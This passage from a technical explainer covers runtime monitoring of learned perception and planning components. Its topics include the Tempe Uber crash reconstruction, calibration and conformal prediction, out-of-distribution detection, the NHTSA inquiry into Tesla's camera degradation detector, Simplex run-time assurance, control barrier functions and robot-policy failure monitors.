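| Dirt must not stay in a dangerous part of the image | A blocked view of the runway |
| The monitor must not switch repeatedly between components | An unstable fallback |

Such rules are only as good as their thresholds. He and Schumann report that performance dropped after 2 p.m., but the time limit allows another half hour.

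They also had two trained networks, one that performed better overall and one that was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switched to the second when dirt appeared in certain places. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the monitor. As with the motor's angle, most of the rules could miss a constant error in the outputs.

These rules need named quantities, such as a heading error. A robot arm controlled directly from camera images may have no variable for "the gripper is holding the cup". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, and similar scenes usually have embeddings that are close together. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor treats the situation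 as present when the current image's embedding is close enough to the embedding of any reference image.

In one example, the rule G(*p*) requires the object to remain ungrasped, and *p* holds while the distance to the reference images is at most 0.409. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth distance, recorded when the gripper grasps the object, exceeds the threshold and breaks the rule.

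Engineers set the threshold using labelled recordings. For each recording, they find the largest distance at which the situation was actually present. With 99 recordings and a permitted error of 10%, they use the 90th smallest of these distances. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold whenever the situation is present. This guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves to a place unlike those in the recordings.

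In a simulated driving task, this method raised the share of goal arrivals that the monitor recognized from 83% to 93%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. On five recordings of real robot arms, the monitor's average F1 score, which combines these two shares, was 0.81. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model and a weak comparison by 2026, scored 0.39.

The monitor put the phases of the task in the right order in four of the five recordings. It failed when the network computed similar embeddings for two different phases. Because the monitor is itself a learned model, it can share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

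### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed what the software did. The distances below are estimates from the reported speeds.

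| Time before impact | Distance | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the software treated as static |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | The class changed to "vehicle" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 74 to 52 m | The class alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | The class changed to "bicycle" |
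| 1.5 s | 28 m | The class changed to unknown, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | The class changed back to "bicycle"; steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | The suppression ended and the car began to slow down |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early and kept tracking her. The failure was in the handoff between the perception and prediction software. Each time her classification changed, the prediction software stopped using her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification held briefly, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never predicted that she would cross the road, and the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from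 a crosswalk.

The one-second suppression was a kind of downstream check. Uber had added it because false alarms from the perception software could cause unnecessary hard braking, and the delay gave the system time to verify the hazard. But the designers had not made sure there was enough time for that delay. The car hit her at about 39 mph. If it had braked from 43 mph at 7 m/s² when the suppression began, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph.

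The four methods would have performed very differently here. The table assumes that she walked at 1.4 m/s and that the lidar could reliably detect a movement of 0.7 m.

| Method | What it would have found | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | The class changed from "other" to "vehicle" and back | Between 3.8 and 2.7 s |
| Agreement between sensors | Radar and lidar both reported an object, so a test for missing objects would have passed | No alarm |
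| Comparison with the car's own motion | After correction for the car's movement, a "static" object was crossing the road | About 4.7 s |
| Formal rule allowing three class changes in 20 s | A fourth change | 2.6 s at the latest |

Braking at 7 m/s² from 45 mph, the car needed about 29 m to stop. Even the alarm at 2.6 s would have come with 50 m left, about one second before full braking had to begin. The motion check would have raised the earliest alarm, but only if the consumer had kept its own record of positions.

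The separate lidar detector in *Perception Simplex* would probably not have helped, because its monitor does not check an obstacle further once it finds it in the learned detector's list. Comparing speeds with radar would also have been a weak check, because radar directly measures only movement towards or away from the sensor, and she was walking across the road. The method of Han and colleagues checks for a prepared list of camera faults, none of which had occurred.

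Learned detectors often change an object's class, so a car that braked hard at every change would be dangerous in traffic. At Tempe, it would have been better to keep the positions and discard only the class. Uber made that change after the crash and removed the one-second suppression. It told investigators that it had replayed the sensor data through the revised software, and that the car would have begun braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact.

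The Safety Board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

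## Can a model's confidence, or a second model, show that its output is wrong?

The camera network can send the controller a distance, a class and a number that indicates how much to trust them. The number may be a class probability, an estimate of uncertainty or a score for how unusual the image was. A second model can also evaluate the network's output. The controller can compare any of these signals with a threshold, but they all come from models fitted to data, so they can also be wrong, often on the same images that the network gets wrong.

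### Class probabilities and error estimates

A classifying network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If a classifier's scores (logits) for "car", "lorry" and "road sign" are 6, 2 and 1, softmax gives "car" a probability of 97.6%. Logits of −4, −8 and −9 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The second set might come from an image of a boat on the road, which fits none of the classes but fits "car" least badly. In their review *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn that softmax merely normalizes the scores and often gives overconfident results.

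The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum in the formula's denominator, which is about 6 for the first image and −4 for the second. The score helps only if unfamiliar objects produce low logits, but a network can also give them high ones.

A low probability can be misleading too. If the network is split evenly between "van" and "lorry", its confidence in each is 50%, but the car should brake for either.

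Distances need a different method, because softmax applies only to classes. Developers can train the network to output a standard deviation σ along with each distance μ. For a true distance *y*, training minimizes

(*y* − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ.

A large σ reduces the penalty for a large error, while the second term discourages the network from always reporting a large σ. The network therefore learns how big its errors usually are on images like those in its training data. For the flatbed trailer, it computes σ from the same internal values that produced the wrong distance, so it may report 60 m with a standard deviation of only 2 m.

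An overestimate of σ can also weaken other checks. The residual test described earlier rejected a distance of 46 m because its statistic, 9, was above the threshold of 6.63. If the controller took the measurement variance from the network, and the network output 9 m² instead of 3.2 m², the statistic would fall to 3.7 and the test would accept the false distance. The controller should therefore limit the variance it accepts.

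None of these numbers exists for an object that the network leaves off its list.

### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose engineers compare 10,000 of the camera network's classifications with the correct labels.

| Confidence | Number of detections | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 1,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 70% to 90% | 2,000 | 80% | 70% |
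| Over 90% | 7,000 | 97% | 92% |

The network is overconfident in every row. The average gap, weighted by the number of detections, is 6 percentage points.

Engineers can reduce the gap by dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits the labelled data. A temperature of 2 lowers the 97.6% in the earlier example to 82%. The most likely class doesn't change, so the network still makes the same mistakes.

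Better calibration also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the controller accepts only detections with over 90% confidence, it rejects 1,050 of the 1,610 errors in the table, along with 1,950 correct detections, and accepts the other 560 errors. If the network gave every detection a confidence of 83.9%, its overall accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the controller couldn't use that confidence to tell errors from correct detections.

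The figures also apply only to conditions like those in the labelled data. A network calibrated in daylight may be badly overconfident in fog.

### Disagreement between several networks

Developers can train several networks for the same task (an ensemble), for example with different random starting weights, and compare their outputs. The networks should agree on familiar images, because the training data determine the answer, but their outputs may differ on unfamiliar ones.

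The table gives invented outputs for a vehicle 25 m away.

| Situation | Five reported distances | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar car | 24, 25, 25, 25 and 26 m | 0.7 m |
| A trailer that the networks judge differently | 25, 33, 41, 56 and 60 m | 14.9 m |
| A trailer that all five mistake for a larger, more distant one | 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 m | 1.6 m |

The ensemble catches the second case but misses the third. All five networks learned from the same images, which contained no low flatbed trailers, so they can easily make the same mistake.

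When several networks classify the same image, their disagreement can reveal more than their average probability. Suppose four networks give an average of 50% for "van" and 50% for "lorry". If each network is split evenly, the image is probably ambiguous, perhaps because the vehicle is far away. If two are certain of "van" and two of "lorry", the networks have learned different rules. Engineers distinguish these cases using entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two classes and 0 bits for certainty. They subtract the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which gives 0 bits for the ambiguous image and 1 bit for the disagreement.

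The camera network needs 40 ms per image, so running an ensemble of five one after another on one processor would take 200 ms, longer than the controller's 170 ms timeout. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular alternative, runs a single network several times and switches off a random selection of its internal units each time. This avoids training and storing several networks but still requires repeated runs. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, while faster approximations may be too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

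### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors, such as the camera network's errors in estimating distance, to calculate a range with a stated chance of containing the right answer.

1. Engineers collect *n* images that they didn't use in training and measure the true distance for each.
2. They calculate the size of the network's error on each image and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
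3. They choose a permitted failure rate α and take the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This error is *q*.
4. On the road, the controller receives the reported distance plus or minus *q*.

With 999 images and a failure rate of 5%, *q* is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 4 m, a reported distance of 60 m becomes a range from 56 m to 64 m. A cautious controller would use 56 m. For classification, the same method produces a set of labels, such as "van or lorry".

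The range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 95% if the old images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 950, and therefore within the range, 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the range is then wider. The same method gave the 90% guarantee for the robot arm's image threshold in the previous section.

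A 5% failure rate is high for a car, because at 20 images a second it allows an average of one bad range every second. Lower rates require far more data, and a useful range at a failure rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 exchangeable images. Successive video frames are nearly identical and don't count as separate examples, so most of those images would have to come from different encounters.

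The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 90% of the images come from daytime and 10% from night, and the range contains the true distance in 98% of daytime cases but only 68% of night-time ones. The average is the guaranteed 95%, but for a car that drives only at night, the range is right 68% of the time. The drop can't be detected from the output, because the range is still plus or minus 4 m.

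Engineers can correct for a known change by giving more weight to recordings that resemble the new conditions, provided they have enough such recordings. Another method adjusts the range during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. But this method needs the true distance soon after each prediction. If a radar can supply that distance, the controller can compare the two sensors directly.

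### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All these numbers are least dependable on images unlike the recordings that engineers used to train and test the network. Many researchers therefore try to detect such out-of-distribution inputs. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

where *x* is a list of measurements from the new image or from inside the network, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those measurements in the training data. It extends the residual test to many values at once. A bright image with few edges can get a high score even if its brightness and number of edges are each within the normal range, because the combination is rare.

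The score can be high for a harmless reason, such as a new road surface, and low for a trailer that produces the same internal values as an open road.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers have been testing monitors against the wrong goal. A consumer of the model's output needs to know whether that output is wrong, but even a perfect out-of-distribution detector shows only whether the input is unfamiliar.

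| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Accepts a good output | Accepts a bad output |
| Unfamiliar input | Rejects a good output | Rejects a bad output |

They also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness and to 55.2% when they tripled it. It isn't obvious when the images become unfamiliar, but anyone with the correct labels can count the errors.

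For the main experiment, the researchers paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool a network. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 cases. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector and count how many of each network's errors it caught.

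The perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, even with new kinds of object, where every answer is necessarily wrong. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed more with altered and adversarial images, and it also rejected many correct answers.

Based on the brightness figures, for example, the network would make 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images and 4,480 on 10,000 images at three times the brightness. A detector that flagged every brightened image and no ordinary ones would still miss 12% of the errors, and it would discard 5,520 correct answers.

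These results are probably too favourable to the detector, because new kinds of object are rarer on most roads than in such a test. If only 1% of 10,000 images showed new kinds of object, the network would get all 100 of those wrong and about 624 of the rest. The perfect detector would catch only the first 100, or 14% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an image if the network's internal values fall outside the limits recorded in training, caught the most errors, but it didn't have this advantage when they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images. They raised its average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision, by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified.

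The distinction between the two goals also applies to a car, but the percentages don't, because the experiments used small pictures of single objects. The distinction fits the motor experiment described earlier, in which out-of-distribution detectors flagged as few as 5% of samples with a harmful sensor offset.

### The case for checking inputs anyway

Calibration figures and conformal ranges are valid only in conditions like those in which engineers measured them. The network's confidence can't show whether the car is still in those conditions, but an input check can test this. A controller can do so without a learned model, for example by comparing the time of day or the car's speed with the limits of the test data.

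The German Aerospace Center tested this approach on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that checks a landing pad for people using a downward-facing camera. The network's operational design domain, meaning the conditions engineers designed it for, required the drone to fly 20 m to 50 m above the ground at no more than 10 m/s, inside a set area of the airfield, with the camera within 10° of vertical.

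One monitor compared these limits with data from the drone's other sensors. A second monitor measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edges of each image. The software marked the network's output as trustworthy only if both monitors passed.

The drone made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. Eleven of the flights were over mannequins, and some were deliberately outside the limits. The engineers labelled 587 of the images by hand.

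| Images | Share of reported people that were real | Share of real people that the network found |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 74% | 51% |
| Only those within the flight limits | 96% | 87% |

The "people" here were mannequins. The limits clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins within the limits, and the monitor would have passed those images as trustworthy. The comparison doesn't show how many good results the limits would reject in ordinary operation, because the engineers chose flights that went outside the limits.

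For the last flight, the engineers stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to blur the image. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed. The share of edge pixels, those that differ sharply from their neighbours, never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. A threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image in the test. But a smooth, empty surface might also have few edges, and the flights covered only one airfield in good weather.

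The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's draft guidance, which Torens and colleagues apply to their design, calls for monitoring the inputs, the outputs and the network's confidence. The drone's monitors only informed an operator, because the engineers had not yet connected them to the autopilot.

### A second model trained to predict failure

Fixed limits on blur or haze don't account for their combined effect. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to judge this effect on a classifier of German speed-limit signs. The classifier was 98% accurate on clear images.

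The researchers first made the images worse in a controlled way. To add haze, they mixed each pixel *x* with a haze colour *C*:

*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*,

where ε is the strength of the haze. To add blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Five levels of each effect gave 25 combinations, and applying them to 4,110 images produced 102,750 examples.

They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination and assigned a response to it.

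| Classifier's accuracy | Combinations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 15 | Normal driving |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limited top speed |
| Under 40% | 3 | Stop, or hand over to a person |

The second network learned to predict the response from a single image and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "normal driving".

Every image in a combination gets the same label, whether or not the classifier read that sign correctly, so the 92% is not the share of misread signs that the monitor detects. If the classifier's accuracy on a combination is 60%, the correct monitor output is a lower speed for all the images, including the 60% that the classifier got right. In the "normal driving" group, the classifier may misread up to three signs in ten without an alarm. The monitor therefore assesses the conditions, much as the drone's edge measure does, but it accounts for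 their combined effect on this particular classifier.

The test was also easier than real driving. The haze and blur were artificial and covered each image evenly. The researchers shuffled the altered images before dividing them into training and test sets, so different versions of the same photograph could appear in both. Vardal and colleagues call for more realistic tests and suggest warning only after several high-risk images, to reduce false alarms.

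### How the methods compare

Ferreira and colleagues group the methods by where they take their information from. The main trade-offs in their review are as follows.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on class probabilities | Only the network's output | Detects actual errors less well than unfamiliar inputs |
| Ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout | Several runs for each image | Computing time |
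| Network with a built-in option to reject | Joint training of both functions | Any change to the monitor means retraining the network |
| Image statistics | The camera image | Misses new kinds of object |
| Autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds normal images | A second trained network | May find different images difficult from those that defeat the monitored network |
| Values inside the network | Access to its hidden layers | Researchers disagree about which layers and methods work best |
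| Second sensor | A lidar or another camera | Can check positions and shapes, but rarely classes |

The review found conflicting results and inconsistent tests, and it does not name a best method. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods that had done well in the papers that introduced them gave unsatisfactory results. The review describes combining methods as promising but says it is still difficult to choose the right combinations.

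A monitor can also score well on a benchmark but raise too many false alarms for use in a vehicle. One common measure is the share of bad inputs that a monitor catches when its threshold is set to accept 95% of good ones. At 20 images a second, that threshold rejects a good image about once a second. A threshold with few enough false alarms for a car may catch far fewer bad inputs.

### Tesla's camera degradation detection

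Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has used a monitor of this kind on public roads. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. As part of that change, it introduced software to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust degrade what the cameras can see. The driver must supervise FSD, so a warning is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to react.

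A radar can measure distance separately when the camera image is poor, while a degradation detector can only warn that the image is poor. The regulator's documents don't describe how Tesla's earlier software compared the two sensors, so they don't show how much protection the change removed.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes that occurred after cars using FSD entered areas of poor visibility. In one, in November 2023, a car struck and killed a pedestrian.

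In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. Some claims in its closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact | NHTSA's finding so far |
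| An updated detector, if installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis, reported by NHTSA |
| Gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes | NHTSA's inference from limits that Tesla described |
| A new way of reading the camera sensor, "direct photon counting", eliminates degradation from glare | Tesla's public claim |
| The detector has a defect that prevents it from recognizing poor visibility and warning the driver appropriately | Allegation under investigation |

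Tesla started work on the updated detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own account, the update might have made a difference in only a third of the crashes. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions among Tesla's responses. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the detector and the perception software failed together.

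Nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails. That would require the number of drives in poor visibility and the number of correct warnings, and neither figure is public. On 2 July 2026, the regulator asked Tesla for the data that would help to answer this. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks about two versions of the detector, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each one, it requests the following:

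- the size of the training and test data, and how many examples include fog, glare or dust;
- the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and correct passes;
- the decision threshold, and whether Tesla changed it because of photon counting.

These questions suggest that the detectors are learned models that depend on training data, as the speed-sign monitor does. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks whether changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility increased missed detections.

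According to the request, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The request covers Tesla's reasons for these changes and all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title alone proves little because, according to *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, the document isn't public and could concern a very specific technical case. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to the article.

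Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. As of early October, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or any other outcome.

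## How can a consumer check a plan or command from a learned policy?

A policy is a component that chooses actions. Developers often fit a learned policy to recordings of human drivers or robot operators. Suppose the motorway car uses a learned planner. Ten times a second, the planner publishes a plan for the next 5 s, with ten points spaced 0.5 s apart. Each point gives a position, a heading and a speed.

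The controller can check this plan more directly than it can check an object list. To find out whether the camera network has missed a trailer, it needs another source of information about the road. A plan describes what the car will do, so the controller can simulate the consequences before the car moves. The simulation works the same way whether a neural network or a hand-written program produced the plan. It needs a simple model of the car and the positions of any obstacles, but those positions can be wrong.

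### Tests on a planned path

The controller starts with the tests that need the least computation, which check that the plan is complete and current. All ten points must be present, with valid numbers and increasing times. A plan that covers only 2 s is too short, because the car needs over 4 s to stop from 25 m/s at 6 m/s². Like any message that combines several inputs, the plan should also include the capture time of the oldest sensor data used to make it.

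Next, the car must be physically able to drive the path. In a bend of radius *R*, a car at speed *v* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*R*. At 25 m/s and a radius of 50 m, that is 12.5 m/s², but ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide only about 8 m/s². The speeds must also match the spacing of the points. At a steady 25 m/s, points half a second apart in time should be 12.5 m apart, so if they are 15 m apart, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

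A new plan should also continue from the last one. It has to begin at the car's present position, speed and heading, because if it begins 0.5 m to the left, the controller will steer sharply to get there. This test should cover only the start of the plan. If a load falls off the lorry ahead, the rest of the plan may have to change completely, and a strict limit on changes would reject the swerve that avoids the load. Plans can also alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Each plan may be acceptable on its own, but the car keeps heading for the obstacle, so the controller should count how often the plans switch sides.

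To test for collisions, the controller moves an outline of the car along the path and checks whether it overlaps any object's predicted outline at the same moment. It has to fill in the positions between the points, or it could miss a pedestrian standing in one of the 12.5 m gaps. The result also depends on the predictions. If the controller assumes the vehicle ahead will hold its speed, it will accept plans that end in a crash when that vehicle brakes. Stricter methods calculate every position another vehicle could reach, which is safer but leaves the car little room in dense traffic.

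Finally, the car must always be able to stop. Suppose the road is clear for 60 m, up to a bend that hides the rest. The controller allows 300 ms for missed plans and for the brakes to respond. A plan that holds 25 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time, and braking at 6 m/s² then takes

25² / (2 × 6) = 52.1 m.

The total is 59.6 m, so the plan passes. A plan that accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 7.6 m in the same 300 ms and reaches 25.6 m/s, and braking from that speed takes another 54.6 m. The total is 62.2 m, so the controller rejects the plan, even though the car would hit nothing during those 300 ms. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², even the steady plan would need 85.6 m.

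The controller stores the stopping manoeuvre that goes with each plan it accepts. If the next plan fails a test or never arrives, the car can carry out the stored stop. It moves on to a new plan only when that plan also has a safe stop. (Stopping in a motorway lane has its own dangers, so the fallback needs careful design.)

### The Simplex architecture and run-time assurance

The stored stop is a special case of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s to upgrade control software safely while the system runs. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* presented the architecture as a general way to use software that engineers can't fully verify.

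The design has an untrusted controller, a trusted controller and a switch. The untrusted controller can be as complex as a neural network. The trusted one is simple enough for engineers to verify, and it must keep the system safe but may do the job slowly or abandon it. The switch passes on the untrusted controller's commands until they threaten safety, then gives control to the trusted one. The safety argument therefore depends on the trusted controller, the switch and the data they use.

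ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with complex functions, calls this approach run-time assurance. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with preset limits. When the complex function is about to push the aircraft past a limit, a switch replaces its output with that of a trusted recovery function.

The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still recover. The recoverable set contains every state from which the trusted controller can take over immediately and keep the system safe from then on. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m behind a stationary lorry, hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set of a controller that can only brake, because stopping takes 52.1 m.

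The switch must act before the car reaches the edge of this set, because the trusted controller needs time to take effect. In each cycle, the switch calculates the state the untrusted command would lead to by the time the trusted controller could act. It accepts the command only if that state is recoverable. The stopping test above does this with a 300 ms allowance for this delay.

A more capable trusted controller has a larger recoverable set. If it can also steer into an empty lane, the switch can intervene later and less often. But it must check that the lane is empty, which makes the controller harder to verify.

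### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, while a control barrier function can be used to change it only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function *h* of the system's state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then accepts a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, as long as some available command always satisfies the inequality.

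For example, suppose a policy directly sets the speed *u* of a warehouse cart driving straight towards a wall. If *h* is the distance to the wall, then d*h*/d*t* is −*u*, and the inequality becomes *u* ≤ γ*h*. With γ = 0.5 per second, the cart may travel at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m from the wall and up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away. At 4 m, the filter reduces a command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a command of 1 m/s unchanged.

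Distance alone is a poor choice of *h* for a car, because the inequality could demand a drop in speed that the brakes can't deliver. A better choice is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop,

*h* = *x* − *v*²/2*a*,

where *x* is the distance to a stationary obstacle and *a* is the braking deceleration. If *u* now stands for the car's acceleration, d*h*/d*t* is −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the inequality becomes

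*u* ≤ *a*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

For the motorway car at 25 m/s, with *a* = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to the obstacle | Distance left after a stop, *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 47.9 m | 5.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 27.9 m | 0.7 m/s² |
| 60 m | 7.9 m | −4.1 m/s² |
| 52.1 m | 0 m | −6 m/s², which is full braking |

A larger γ makes the car brake later and harder. The proof assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, so a controller that runs 100 times a second needs a small extra margin. It also assumes that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s² and that the distance is correct.

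### Commands that are safe but defeat the mission

A vehicle can drive safely and still fail at its job, for example by skipping a delivery. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extended run-time assurance to this problem. In their simulations, a car had to pass set checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal before its fuel budget ran out. They injected three types of fault into its high-level commands:

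- checkpoint faults, which made the car reach a checkpoint late or skip it;
- restricted-zone faults, which sent the car close to a forbidden area or through it;
- future-infeasibility faults, which delayed the car until it could no longer finish within its budget.

Before the car carried out a command, the monitor predicted the next few steps. It rejected the command if any step would be unsafe or would make the mission impossible, and a fallback then kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. Each method was tested in 108 runs with faults.

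| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex switch for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Check of the present mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Prediction of driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 15% |

Checking the present state detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often detected them too late. The car also completed more missions when predictions reached further ahead: just over half with one or two steps, and 72% to 73% with four or more. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a learned driving policy completed 28% of its missions alone and 75% with the monitor.

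The comparison favours the new monitor because the driving-safety methods were not designed to detect a skipped checkpoint. With four steps of prediction, the monitor rejected 8% of good commands in fault-free runs, but this false-alarm test was small. The results for each setting differ by multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six runs.

Tsai and Hariri found that in all 30 runs that failed despite the monitor, the fallback had taken over but couldn't save the mission. Driving safety also failed in 24 of them. In dense traffic, this fallback wasn't the dependable trusted controller that a Simplex design needs, so better detection alone wouldn't have been enough.

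### Robot policies that output sequences of actions

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They often output a short sequence of actions, such as the next 16 positions of a gripper. The robot carries out some of these actions and then requests a new sequence based on new images.

A controller can check a robot policy's sequence of actions for collisions and for violations of joint and speed limits, much as it can check a car's path. These tests don't show whether the gripper will close on a mug or beside it, and contact between objects is hard to simulate. Researchers therefore build failure detectors from recordings of earlier runs.

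*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) describes Sentinel, an early monitor that compares successive action sequences from a policy. Suppose the policy outputs 16 actions and the robot carries out 8 before requesting more. The last 8 actions of the old sequence cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one, so they should roughly agree. A single disagreement is weak evidence of failure, because a good policy may choose at random between two ways around a bottle. Sentinel therefore samples many sequences at each request and measures how much they differ from the previous group over the shared period. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold based on successful runs.

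A policy that consistently puts a mug in the wrong place passes this test. To catch such failures, Sentinel also gives a vision-language model video of the run, the task and its time limit, and prompts it to report whether the robot is failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction between erratic behaviour and lack of progress. In the 2024 tests on simulated and real mobile robots, Sentinel detected over 97% of failures. The vision-language model GPT-4o took 14 s on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to knock something over.

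Later monitors read the policy's internal values instead. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on these values from both successful and failed runs. The network adds less than 1 ms to each step. On tasks left out of training, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 78% of the time, averaged over four simulated test sets, compared with 74% for the best competing method and 50% for random guessing. The researchers also tested the monitor on a real robot arm, with 60 recorded runs of each of 13 tasks.

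Failed runs are hard to collect and may not include the kinds of failure that occur later. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, a monitor trained only on successful runs. It calculates how unusual the robot's current observations are and compares the result with a conformal threshold that changes during the task.

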